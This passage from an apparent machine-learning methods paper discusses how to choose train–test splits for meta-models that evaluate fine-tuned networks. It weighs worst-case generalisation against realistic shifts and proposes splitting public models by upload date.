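The other complaint, that strict splits test unrealistic shifts, is stronger. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask why anyone should expect a classifier trained on photographs to recognise cartoons, when the easiest solution would be to collect a few labelled cartoons. Similarly, someone who wants to rank networks on a new dataset can often train and test a few dozen of them and adjust the meta-model. Although Dziugaite and colleagues insist on the worst case, even they do not require a theory to hold in every possible environment.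 Their example is a bound on a linear classifier's error that depends on the size of its weights. The bound is valid for normally trained classifiers, but rescaling the weights afterwards makes it meaningless without changing any predictions. Rejecting the bound for that reason would mean giving up something that works in the cases where people use it.

The split should therefore match the meta-model's intended use. A company that checks fine-tuned copies of its own model needs to hold out recipes, tasks and perhaps training lengths, but not parent models. An auditor of public models does need to hold out parents, because new base models keep appearing. A realistic way to split public models is by upload date, training on those published before a cutoff and testing on later ones, with later copies of earlier models removed. The test set then contains the mixture of new parents, recipes and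 architectures that users actually encountered, although the results don't show which of these changes caused a failure.
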